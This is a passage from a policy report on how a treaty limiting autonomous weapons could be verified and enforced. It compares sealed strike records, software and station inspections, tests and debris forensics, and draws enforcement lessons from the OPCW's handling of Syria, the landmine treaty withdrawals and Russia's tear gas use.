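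A matching fingerprint does not prove that the file is truthful, because a false file can be fingerprinted just as well as a true one. The state owns the cameras, the console and the software that connects them, so it could feed the console a staged scene or let a program issue the order under an operator's key. Depositing the fingerprint early still makes lying harder, because the state has to commit to an account before it knows what others filmed. If the file shows an empty road and a bystander's video shows a bus beside the truck, the state cannot change the file without breaking the match.

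Even a genuine file may not answer the main question. It might show that software highlighted the truck and that the operator pressed a button half a second later. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty to set detailed standards for such cases. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and the operator would have to take one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to start the attack. The elements that the CCW expert group agreed in September 2026 require control and human judgement but set no standard this specific. Without one, inspectors could not determine whether pressing the button after half a second broke a rule.

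A match between a record and its fingerprint does not prove that the state recorded every strike. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggested that the treaty body might open some records at random as well as those of suspicious attacks. If one record in 50 showed a violation and the body opened 100, it would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. But it can only choose from the records it knows about, so it would never select the record of a strike with no fingerprint, just as INF inspectors could never visit an undeclared site.

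To find an unrecorded strike, investigators have to start from the damage. If they can establish when a drone hit a building, they can look for a fingerprint with that timestamp. If there is none, the state may have used an unregistered weapon, shelling may have destroyed the console, or the drone may have belonged to someone else.

The number of records to open is as much a political choice as a statistical one. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the numbers of inspections that the two sides proposed in the talks before the 1963 test ban came from political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismologists.

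### Cost, secrecy and single-use drones

Altmann thinks the extra equipment would cost a negligible amount compared with the weapons, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. That is plausible for a large reusable drone but less convincing for cheap drones that destroy themselves, and any glass box they carry, on impact. According to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones.

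For single-use weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station compute both hashes. Because the weapon no longer computes its own hash, all the evidence is in one place, under the state's control. The method also depends on a working link. If jamming cuts the link after an operator has marked a vehicle, the drone may still attack lawfully, but its last data never reaches the station.

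Inspecting all this equipment in person would take a lot of work. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 people enforcing its convention. A body that made 3,000 visits a year to a force of one million registered drones would have to check more than 330 drones per visit to see each one once a year. Altmann's remote collection would reduce the work, but the body would then depend on boxes it rarely saw.

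Those boxes would spend most of their time in the hands of the state they were meant to check. Altmann's 2024 article, *Verification Is Possible*, acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and assumes that governments with ample resources will try to defeat the checks, which is also a sensible assumption for weapons.

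Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the treaty body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but the database also stores times that would show how often each console had ordered attacks. During a war, an enemy could use these times to follow the pace of a drone campaign. Collecting the hashes later reduces this danger but gives the state more time with unsupervised access to the box.

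Gubrud and Altmann want a state under investigation to be able to reveal selected details of a record, but inspectors need the entire file to recompute its hash. Adding a Merkle tree, a standard technique in computer security, would solve this. The console would divide the record into pieces, hash each one, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash remained, and deposit that hash. With 1,024 pieces, the state could reveal one and prove that it belongs to the record by supplying only ten other hashes. It could show the operator's command and keep the drone's video secret, though inspectors would then know less about what the operator saw.

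Logs that reveal tampering have long been used outside warfare. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence of decisions by AI systems, notes that such logs are older than today's AI and that Certificate Transparency, a public logging system for website security certificates, uses Merkle trees on a large scale. The paper also distinguishes record-keeping from control. The European Union's AI Act covers automatic records and human oversight in separate articles, and keeping good logs does not by itself satisfy the oversight article.

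No one has yet tested the full scheme on weapons. Altmann wrote in 2024 that it needed further research, starting with simulations, and that later hardware tests would require governments to cooperate. He suggested following earlier projects such as the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised checking the dismantlement of nuclear warheads.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device", which would tap the network traffic of an AI data centre and process it so that both sides could trust a later check. The device's purpose is much like that of the glass box, but data centres are easier to monitor than drones. A data centre stays in one place and its cables pass through points that inspectors can watch, whereas drones move, lose contact and blow up.

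### Control stations and data links

Inspectors would have to visit control stations to confirm that the glass boxes worked, and they would also learn how many stations a unit had. If each attack ties up a station for half an hour, a unit with 20 stations can direct at most 40 attacks an hour. If it carried out 200 in an hour, it would have to produce records that explained them.

Inspectors could also check whether a vehicle has a data link to an operator. Gubrud points out that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor such a link is probably meant to operate autonomously, though finding a link would not show whether a vehicle is autonomous.

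Inspecting control stations requires the owner to open its bases and name its stations. This could expose where operators work, which frequencies they use and how they protect their signals, which would help an enemy jam or attack them. Inspectors could also miss some stations, since the station for a small drone may be a handheld controller and a pair of goggles. Altmann recommends that a treaty oblige states to accept inspections of their bases, preferably by an international body like the one for chemical weapons. Inspectors visited bases under the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, but they counted hardware and did not check who gave the orders.

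### Checks on the software

Mittelsteadt tries to avoid requiring inspectors to read all of a weapon's code. A drone has subsystems for navigation, communication, targeting and firing, and the treaty concerns only some of them. He would divide the subsystems into closed zones, which inspectors never see and assume contain AI, and "verification zones", which they can examine.

On an armed drone, the part that releases the weapon would be a verification zone. All instructions to it would pass through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts orders only from approved sources. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code to see where an order to fire can come from. They must assume that AI could send the order if a closed zone is one of the possible sources. If the order can come only over the operator's link, the closed zones cannot fire the weapon.

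This is a clever way to shrink the inspection, but a program in the control station could send the order just as a person could. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the station as well, and they would still need the strike records to know who had used it. Mittelsteadt also expects most existing weapons would need redesigning, that checkpoints might slow them down, and that opening part of a weapon's code would make it more vulnerable to hackers. He thinks armed forces would have to introduce the design gradually as they replaced their systems.

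A weapon's owner could change its code the day after an inspection. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes that inspectors hash the approved code and compare the hash with one taken from the weapon later, or that a device on the weapon make this comparison continuously and broadcast the result. A match would show that the stored code had not changed, but not that the weapon was running it, since the owner might keep a clean copy for the device to read and run another program. Inspectors would still have to establish in the first inspection that the original code was harmless.

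Legitimate updates would also cause problems, because each one changes the hash. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an update just before a conflict could set off an alert and lead other states to assume a violation. They suggest fixing the permitted functions in hardware, for example in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The owner would then have to replace parts either to cheat or to make legitimate improvements to the weapon.

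Mittelsteadt also proposes a method that needs no access to the code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation that varies with what they are running, so a sensor on the weapon could learn the usual patterns and report unfamiliar ones. In an experiment funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers used a nearly identical method to detect malware in small computer systems more than 99% of the time.

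Of the software checks, that experiment comes closest to a trial, but its engineers were looking for intruders' programs, not changes made by the owner. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers all affect the signal, and weapons would meet such conditions constantly. False alarms matter as much as detections. If the sensor gave a false alarm in one check out of a thousand, a force of 10,000 drones checked daily would produce about ten false alarms a day.

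Inspectors could also open the weapon and look for chips designed to run AI. Mittelsteadt regards this as a first check, useful mainly for large vehicles that must process a lot of data quickly. A small drone may need only an ordinary processor, and the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require AI.

When the targeting software is a neural network, inspectors may not be able to tell what it will do, even with complete access to it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrast this with the neutron measurements that distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 under the INF Treaty, which trained experts could check against an objective standard. They judge that methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

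Cryptography might let an owner prove that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which such a proof took 803 seconds for one use of a language model with 13 billion parameters, and estimates that the proof requires about 500,000 times as much computing as the task itself. At that rate, a calculation that takes a hundredth of a second would take well over an hour to prove on the same machine. An army could produce the proofs after the battle, however, and a drone's image-recognition program may be much smaller than a language model. Even so, the proof would establish only which program had run, not whether a person had then made the decision to attack.

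Software checks require the most cooperation from the armed forces, and usually from the manufacturer, and put the most valuable secrets at risk. Nearly all the tools come from computer security. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI but doubts that tools developed by industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

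### Limits on visible features

A treaty could limit a weapon's size, weight, range or payload instead of the decisions it can make. Lamberth and Scharre note that Cold War treaties often did this. The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile whatever warhead they carried, because a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, describes one compromise. In late 2019, supporters and opponents of a ban met in Boston and considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, to rule out tiny drones for killing people. Russell thinks a drone carrying three grams of explosive could kill at close range and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned explosive projectiles lighter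 than 400 grams and which, he says, states still roughly observe.

The 1868 rule was easy to check because anyone can weigh a shell. The proposed minimum weight would be harder to verify because it would apply only to autonomous weapons. An inspector who found a 200-gram armed drone would still have to determine whether a person controlled it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding this problem by banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Like a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, that rule would be easier to verify but much harder to negotiate.

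The threshold also matters, because a minimum of 400 grams would allow the Turkish Kargu-2, which is about the size of a dinner plate and carries roughly 1.4 kilograms of explosive. Russell considers a size limit better than nothing, but he expects that manufacturers would press to lower it, that a black market would appear, and that states would in effect have accepted machines choosing whom to kill.

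A treaty could limit the number of munitions each weapon carries. If an uncrewed aircraft could carry only two missiles, it could attack at most two targets before people had to reload it. Inspectors could check the limit by counting the attachment points, without examining the aircraft's software. The owner could get round the limit by building more aircraft, so the treaty would also need to limit their total number.

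Checking compliance with limits on weapons' visible features reveals little beyond the weapons' number and outward design. Satellites can check some of these limits without the owner's help, but only for large vehicles. States have applied such limits to missiles, bombers and warships for decades, but never as a substitute for a limit on autonomy.

### Observed tests and exercises

Foreign observers could watch a weapon being tested, which can prove that it has an autonomous capability but not that it lacks one. For example, the operator could launch a drone towards an area containing decoy vehicles and then cut the data link. If the drone found and attacked a decoy, the observers would know that it could select and attack a target on its own. If it circled and went home, it might still have that capability, because its owner could have switched the function off for the test.

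Tests work better for rules about behaviour. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states agree on how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships and how armed ones should signal that they are about to use force. Each navy could write its own software, as long as the vessel behaved as agreed. A vessel that broke such a rule in 5% of encounters would have about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake, so a clean record over that many trials would be good evidence that its error rate was below 5%. The result would hold only for that version of the software and for encounters like those in the trials.

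Observers at a military exercise would learn something about a weapon's speed, sensors and tactics, but the owner would choose what to show them. States have long experience with such observation. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, and the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, both provided for it, and Altmann would extend it to uncrewed weapons. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, is a more ambitious model. But the scientists were measuring one physical quantity that the owner could not change with a software update.

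A country that buys a weapon can test it without a treaty, since it owns the weapon and can often make access a condition of the sale. A brief by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, reports that buyers in Africa often have no independent means of checking the software functions that affect targeting or the use of force. It recommends writing enforceable conditions into purchase contracts and building regional centres to test compliance. Exporters may refuse to share code, but the buyer could still run the decoy test many times. Such tests would not cover weapons that a country makes for itself.

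### Exchanging information on weapons reviews

States could tell one another how they review the legality of new weapons. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin's paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that reviewing weapons with more autonomy takes considerable money and technical skill. States therefore have a practical reason to cooperate, since they could identify good methods and cut the cost of testing.

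A useful exchange of information on weapons reviews would cover the questions reviewers ask, the conditions they test weapons under, what they count as human control, and which software changes lead to a new review. Other governments could compare the answers and notice, for example, that one state never repeats a review after an update. The exchange alone would not show them whether a state follows the procedures it describes.

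States would probably share procedures more readily than test results, which might show the distance at which a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and which an enemy could exploit. The United States and India both suggested voluntary exchanges of national practice in September 2026, so this method faces the least resistance, though it is also among the weakest.

Altmann would also have states declare basic facts about remotely controlled weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had states provide photographs of each type of weapon, along with the main-gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks and similar vehicles. For uncrewed weapons, he would include the size. Inspectors, and people who find wreckage, could then compare what they find with the declared types.

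States could also protect the exchanged documents against later rewriting. In a study of biological weapons, SIPRI (2026) suggests using distributed ledgers, databases that several parties share, to log when someone created, updated or sent a record. Like the hash of a strike, the ledger would show when a statement was made but not whether it was true.

### Debris and witnesses

Investigators can study a crashed drone without the attacker's permission. Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, says that flight logs, images and video could show what the drone did, and that its circuits could show its capabilities. He argues that the lack of any means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously, and that the lack of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it did not.

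The first inference fails if the drone was flying to a target that people chose before launch. Mittelsteadt's point about ordinary processors weakens the second inference for small drones, the kind investigators will most often find. The logs would be better evidence than the parts, because they might show that an operator sent a command seconds before impact, or that the drone changed targets after its last contact.

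Military drones are built to resist forensic analysis. Some destroy themselves and others encrypt their memory. Investigators also lack the reference files that exist for commercial models. The side that collects the wreckage is usually the side that was attacked, as with the 9M729 missile fragments in Ukraine.

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack remains unsettled. In 2021 a United Nations report said that drones including the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Kallenborn notes that Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but accepted that Turkish weapons had the technology to do it. If there had been a sealed record of each attack, investigators could have asked for it.

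Drone forensics is an established field. INTERPOL has published a framework to help police and forensic laboratories deal with drone incidents, and the group Conflict Armament Research traces the origins of parts found on battlefields. Both have worked with real drones, but usually to determine where a drone came from and who flew it. Determining whether anyone was flying it is harder, and Kallenborn calls for more research on this.

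People can also report violations that inspecting the weapons might miss. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A United Nations brief on advanced AI (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do, alongside audits, tamper-resistant records and hardware that attests to its own use. A defector, rather than satellite images, provided the breakthrough in exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme. An army could secretly test targeting software on legal drones, but its engineers would know. They would take a serious risk by speaking out, and outsiders would want documents or data to support their account.

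### The methods compared

| Method | What it could show | Main gap | Who must cooperate | Secrets at risk | Tried on real weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed strike records | A record has not changed, and the order came before the shot | False or missing records | The attacking state, during a war | Timing of attacks, and the contents of opened files | No. Similar logs protect website certificates |
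| Control station inspections | How many attacks people could have directed | Hidden or handheld stations | The owner | Locations, frequencies | Base inspections yes, but not for this purpose |
| Software checks | The inspected code is unchanged, or AI on board cannot fire | Code running elsewhere, quick changes | The owner and the manufacturer | Targeting code, weaknesses | No. Borrowed from computer security |
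| Visible-feature limits | Size, payload or number of munitions | They also restrict remotely controlled weapons | The owner, less so for large vehicles | Few | Yes, on missiles, bombers and ships |
| Observed tests | A weapon can attack alone, or follows a rule on behaviour | A function may be switched off | The owner or a buyer | Performance, tactics | Exercises yes, autonomy no |
| Exchange of weapons reviews | What rules a state says it applies | Nobody checks the statement | All participating states | Few, unless states share test results | Weapons data exchanged, but not to check autonomy |
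| Debris and witnesses | What one weapon did, and sometimes on whose order | Encryption, destruction, biased collectors | Whoever holds the wreckage, or an insider | The attacker's technology | Yes for identifying drones, but not yet reliable for autonomy |

The methods work better in combination. Debris could reveal an unrecorded strike, a count of control stations could show that there are more records than the available crews could have produced, and declared photographs could help match a fragment to a registered drone. A cheater would have to keep several kinds of evidence consistent. If a state refuses all access, however, verifiers can use only satellites, debris and witnesses.

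States could try the sealed records before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests starting with a voluntary version, in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes and confirms on request that a recording is authentic. The two years that governments have set aside to develop an instrument would be long enough for a modest trial on a firing range. People would control some of the attacks but not others, one team would try to forge or omit records, and inspectors would have to identify which attacks were under human control without being told. Their error rate would be the first hard evidence of how well the scheme works.

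## Responding to violations of a treaty on autonomous weapons

If investigators showed that a state had broken a treaty on autonomous weapons, other governments would have to decide how to respond. The elements that the CCW expert group agreed on in September 2026 contain no procedure for this. Existing treaties offer two models. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, a council and formal penalties, while the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely mainly on states' own reports and public disapproval.

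### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks in its civil war. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and agreed to destroy its stocks under the supervision of the OPCW, the convention's permanent body. According to *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), a blog article from The Trench, the government then carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, most with chlorine and some with the nerve agent sarin.

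OPCW investigators confirmed chemical attacks in Syria but had no mandate to identify who was responsible. In August 2015 the OPCW and the United Nations set up a joint team with that mandate, and it usually blamed Syrian government forces. In October 2017 it held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The next month Russia, Syria's main backer, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

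Russia has no veto in the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance if members fail to reach consensus. In June 2018 members voted by 82 to 24 to create their own team to identify perpetrators. In April 2020 this team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah on three days in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

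In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). They had never before used the convention's provision for sanctions. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, which the rules do not count. The motion would have failed if 29 of the abstainers had voted against it.

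This was a small penalty for dropping sarin on a town. Syria could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. The penalty came about three years after the last attack in The Trench's count, so it is impossible to tell whether an earlier suspension would have prevented any. Assad's government never gave in, and rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Syria's new government let the inspectors in. In January 2026 its delegate told the UN Security Council that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites with unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had hidden, and in August its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy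 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). The inspectors had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not search for what was missing without the government's cooperation. Outsiders had similar difficulty with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to complete every required measure before regaining its rights in the OPCW. In November 2025, the members made an exception that let the Council take partial progress into account, but said this set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the OPCW's 26 outstanding issues had still been open in June. On the same day, it approved arrangements for verifying the storage and destruction of the remaining weapons, according to Abdulghany's essay *The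 Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, published by the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

The search for perpetrators has also been slow. In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, which found that a Syrian military helicopter had probably released a cylinder of chlorine at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. A finding made more than nine years after an attack may help a prosecutor, but it comes too late to affect the war.

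### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which lie unexploded until a civilian disturbs them. Neither treaty provides for routine inspections. Members report on their own conduct, and campaigners publicise violations, chiefly through an annual survey called the Landmine Monitor.

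The stigma on landmines weakened among the states that felt most threatened by Russia, which had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025)). These withdrawals, each of which took effect six months after notice, were the first since the treaty came into force in 1999. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

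Ukraine could not free itself from the treaty this way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends stays bound until the war is over (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful, and several members objected at the United Nations. Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. Its case shows that other members may be reluctant to punish a violator they sympathise with.

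The rule against leaving the treaty in wartime was meant to hold states to the ban when they were most tempted to break it. It also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before the war starts.

The Mine Ban Treaty has not collapsed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the latest reporting period, and 162 states remain bound by it (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026). Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. This total is a poor measure of members' compliance, because Myanmar and Syria, the two countries with the most casualties, are not members.

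The cluster munitions convention gained 111 signatures, but Russia and Ukraine never joined and both have used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has damaged the reputations of those who use the weapons, but they do not measure the damage, and it did not stop either army.

### A treaty among willing states

Campaigners still see the cluster munitions convention as a model for getting around the CCW's consensus rule. In 2007 a group of states that had lost patience with the CCW began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. According to Wan and colleagues, these states, unlike those in the CCW talks, committed themselves to a shared goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote, and included civil society groups. In 2021 Human Rights Watch recommended a similar process for autonomous weapons. After the November 2026 conference,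 the ICRC urged states to find a way to act on the General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

A coalition could move faster than the CCW, and reluctant states could not weaken its text. The text could also include checks that the CCW drafts leave out, such as sealed strike records. The coalition could still build on the CCW group's draft, as Blanchard and Goussac recommend states do in whichever forum they choose.

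Critics object that such a treaty would not bind the states that build the most capable weapons, such as the United States, Russia and China. Supporters answer that standards spread to outsiders over time. The landmine withdrawals are evidence against relying on this, because five members of the landmine treaty, facing a powerful non-member, decided that they needed the banned weapon too. Poland took back landmines because of Russia, so it would be unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia was using them.

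The objection is weaker against a ban on weapons that target people. A government might accept that ban whatever its rivals did, because it thought such weapons wrong. It would have much more reason to want reciprocity before limiting the drones it uses against tanks and artillery.

A treaty negotiated by consensus also need not require consensus to respond to violations. Russia and the United States belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can act against a violator by a two-thirds vote. The major military powers accepted this rule for chemical weapons in 1993. They have shown no sign of accepting it for autonomous weapons, but a protocol that included them and allowed such votes would be better than either a coalition without them or a treaty that let each of them block any response.

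### Seven provisions for enforcement

The INF Treaty's weaknesses suggest several provisions that negotiators could include.

| Provision | INF weakness | Who could block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation with a deadline | The commission first met three and a half years after Washington raised the missile with Moscow | An accuser that keeps its suspicion secret | Some accusations on thin evidence |
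| Challenge inspections | No right to visit undeclared sites | States that want to protect their software, or a host that delays | Military secrets |
| Independent fact-finding body | Only the parties judged the evidence | The accused and its allies | Permanent staff and laboratories |
| Inspections without an end date | Inspections stopped in 2001 | Large contributors that stop paying | A permanent budget |
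| Graded suspension | American withdrawal also freed Russia | Allies of the accused, with more than a third of the votes | The violator keeps some benefits of membership |
| Sanctions and export controls | Penalties came late and fell on two design bureaus | Supplier states | Lost trade, some of it civilian |
| Regular revision of definitions | The parties never updated the treaty for armed drones | Any party, if changes need consensus | A chance for opponents to weaken the text |

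A treaty on autonomous weapons could set deadlines for consultation that start whenever a party puts a suspicion in writing. The OPCW's July 2020 ultimatum to Syria is a good model because each step led to the next. Syria had 90 days to act, the OPCW's head had to report within 100 days, and the Council had already decided to recommend action if Syria failed. The penalty followed just over nine months after the ultimatum. Deadlines triggered by a party's written suspicion would not have shortened Washington's delay in raising the Russian missile with Moscow. Letting the treaty's own staff start the process would reduce that problem, provided they had some evidence of their own.

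The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no government has requested one, even against Syria. One reason may be that a request amounts to a public accusation. Negotiators of an autonomous weapons treaty could let each state request a few visits to undeclared sites every year, so that requests would become routine. Visits to look for hidden control stations or unregistered drones would be more useful than software checks and would expose fewer secrets, although some governments might still resist them.

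A treaty on autonomous weapons could set up an independent body with the power to name violators. The OPCW gained a standing team with this power only after Russia used its veto to end an earlier one. Iran called the team's mandate illegal in 2021, and Russia complained that the investigators had exceeded their powers (Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Both objections would be weaker if the treaty itself granted the power from the start. The body would also need a way to receive secret intelligence, and the INF parties had no such arrangement. The OPCW's budget gives a rough guide to the cost. It is $91 million a year, less than that of the US agency that ran the INF inspections.

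A treaty with no end date can still lose its inspections if its members don't pay for them. In November 2026 the OPCW was short of a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026)). By October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for 2026. The OPCW had used up an €8 million reserve and planned to pause operations in December, possibly including its work in Syria. The unpaid €13.6 million is more than the extra €12.3 million that the Syrian work is expected to need in 2027. A larger reserve would help keep inspections running. So would a limit on any one state's share of the budget, though smaller states would then have to pay more.

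Syria lost its votes in the OPCW but kept its obligations, whereas the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty also released Russia from the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set out several steps between these two responses. A violator might first lose its votes, then its access to technology that members share. If the violations continued, the other members might be allowed to exceed a particular limit by a matching amount for a fixed time. The treaty should also let the violator regain its rights in stages. The 2021 decision on Syria set an all-or-nothing condition for restoring its rights, so the OPCW had to make an exception for a Syrian government that was cooperating.

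Matching measures suit some rules better than others, because the Vienna Convention exempts humanitarian protections from suspension. Drafters could therefore separate the rules that protect civilians and wounded soldiers from limits on the number or type of weapons. Members could relax the weapons limits in response to a violation, but would have to keep the protections whatever an enemy did.

**Sanctions and export controls.** Treaty members should agree on penalties before anyone cheats, because a penalty deters only a violator that expects it. The OPCW's members did not do this for Syria, and they urged states to stop supplying it with toxic chemicals and related equipment only in November 2023, ten years after Syria joined. The European Union has imposed its own chemical weapons sanctions, which covered 25 people and six companies by late 2025 (Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization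 for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*).

Export controls on autonomous weapons could cover complete drones, specialised chips and targeting software, but not ordinary cameras and motors, which have too many civilian uses. Treaty members would also have to commit to sanctions directly, because Russia or another permanent member could veto them in the UN Security Council.

**Regular revision.** Scheduled reviews are not always useful, as the CCW's conference of November 2026 showed. One solution is to put technical definitions in an annex that two-thirds of the members can change, while leaving the main prohibitions harder to amend. Governments dislike being bound by changes they voted against. A right to opt out would reassure them, but members would then follow different definitions of the same weapon.

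### A violation by a great power

Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine is the closest current example. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it in war. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Two years later, a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW connected the attack to the Russian military. The evidence included a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that investigators say shows a drone dropping the grenade (Quell 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*).

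Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. It also says that the OPCW has no mandate to investigate in Ukraine, and it complained that the samples in a later case came only from the Ukrainian side (TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). The complaint about the samples has some merit, and a state accused of violating a treaty on autonomous weapons could make the same complaint about drone wreckage.

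The response has been mild. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops and several companies. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*). Russia has also failed four years running to win a seat on the OPCW's Council. Its support fell from 65 votes in 2023, one short of what it needed, to 46 in 2026 (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026)). But Russia could still stand for election, one of the rights that Syria lost in 2021.

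None of this appears to have changed Russia's conduct. Ukraine had recorded more than 4,600 gas attacks by November 2024 (The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*) and more than 14,000 two years later. Both counts are Ukraine's own and may use different definitions, but a threefold rise is hard to reconcile with effective deterrence. News' *Germany accuses Russia of using prohibited chemicals against Ukraine* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign minister calling for "an effective attribution mechanism". Such a mechanism would strengthen the case against Russia but would not give other states any stronger penalty to impose.

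A great power that used banned autonomous weapons would probably face a similar response. Other states could isolate it diplomatically and restrict its imports, but their most useful measures would be military, such as jamming and better air defences, which reduce what the violator gains. A treaty could help by letting members share information about the weapons and by specifying in advance which countermeasures they may take.

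### A violation by a small state

A small state is easier to punish, especially if it imports its drones. Exporters could stop selling it weapons, spare parts and software updates. It would also find it harder to refuse inspections if it had agreed to them in its purchase contracts. Syria nevertheless resisted pressure to comply for years, partly because Russia protected it. If a treaty's members made decisions by two-thirds vote, a protector could not veto a finding that the state had broken the treaty, but it could still supply the state with weapons.

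The other difficulty arises when a small state breaks a treaty to defend itself. Ukraine says it resumed using mines because Russia was using them extensively. Members that support Ukraine against Russia are reluctant to impose sanctions on it, but if they ignore the violation, other states can accuse them of enforcing the rules only against their enemies. Graded penalties would let them record the violation and set conditions for ending it without weakening the country's defence.

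### A violation by an armed group

Armed groups are not parties to treaties, so they have no voting rights to suspend. The joint UN and OPCW inquiry in Syria blamed the Islamic State group for using mustard gas (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*), but suspension and consultation could not apply to it. Armed groups also used landmines, many of them improvised, in countries including Colombia, Myanmar, Pakistan and Mali, according to Human Rights Watch.

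A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to place its obligations on states. It could require its members to make it a crime to build or use banned weapons, to control exports of targeting software, and to help prosecute offenders. Such controls would restrict finished military drones more effectively than drones that an armed group assembled from commercial parts and ran on copied software. Inspectors would also seldom be able to reach territory that the group held.

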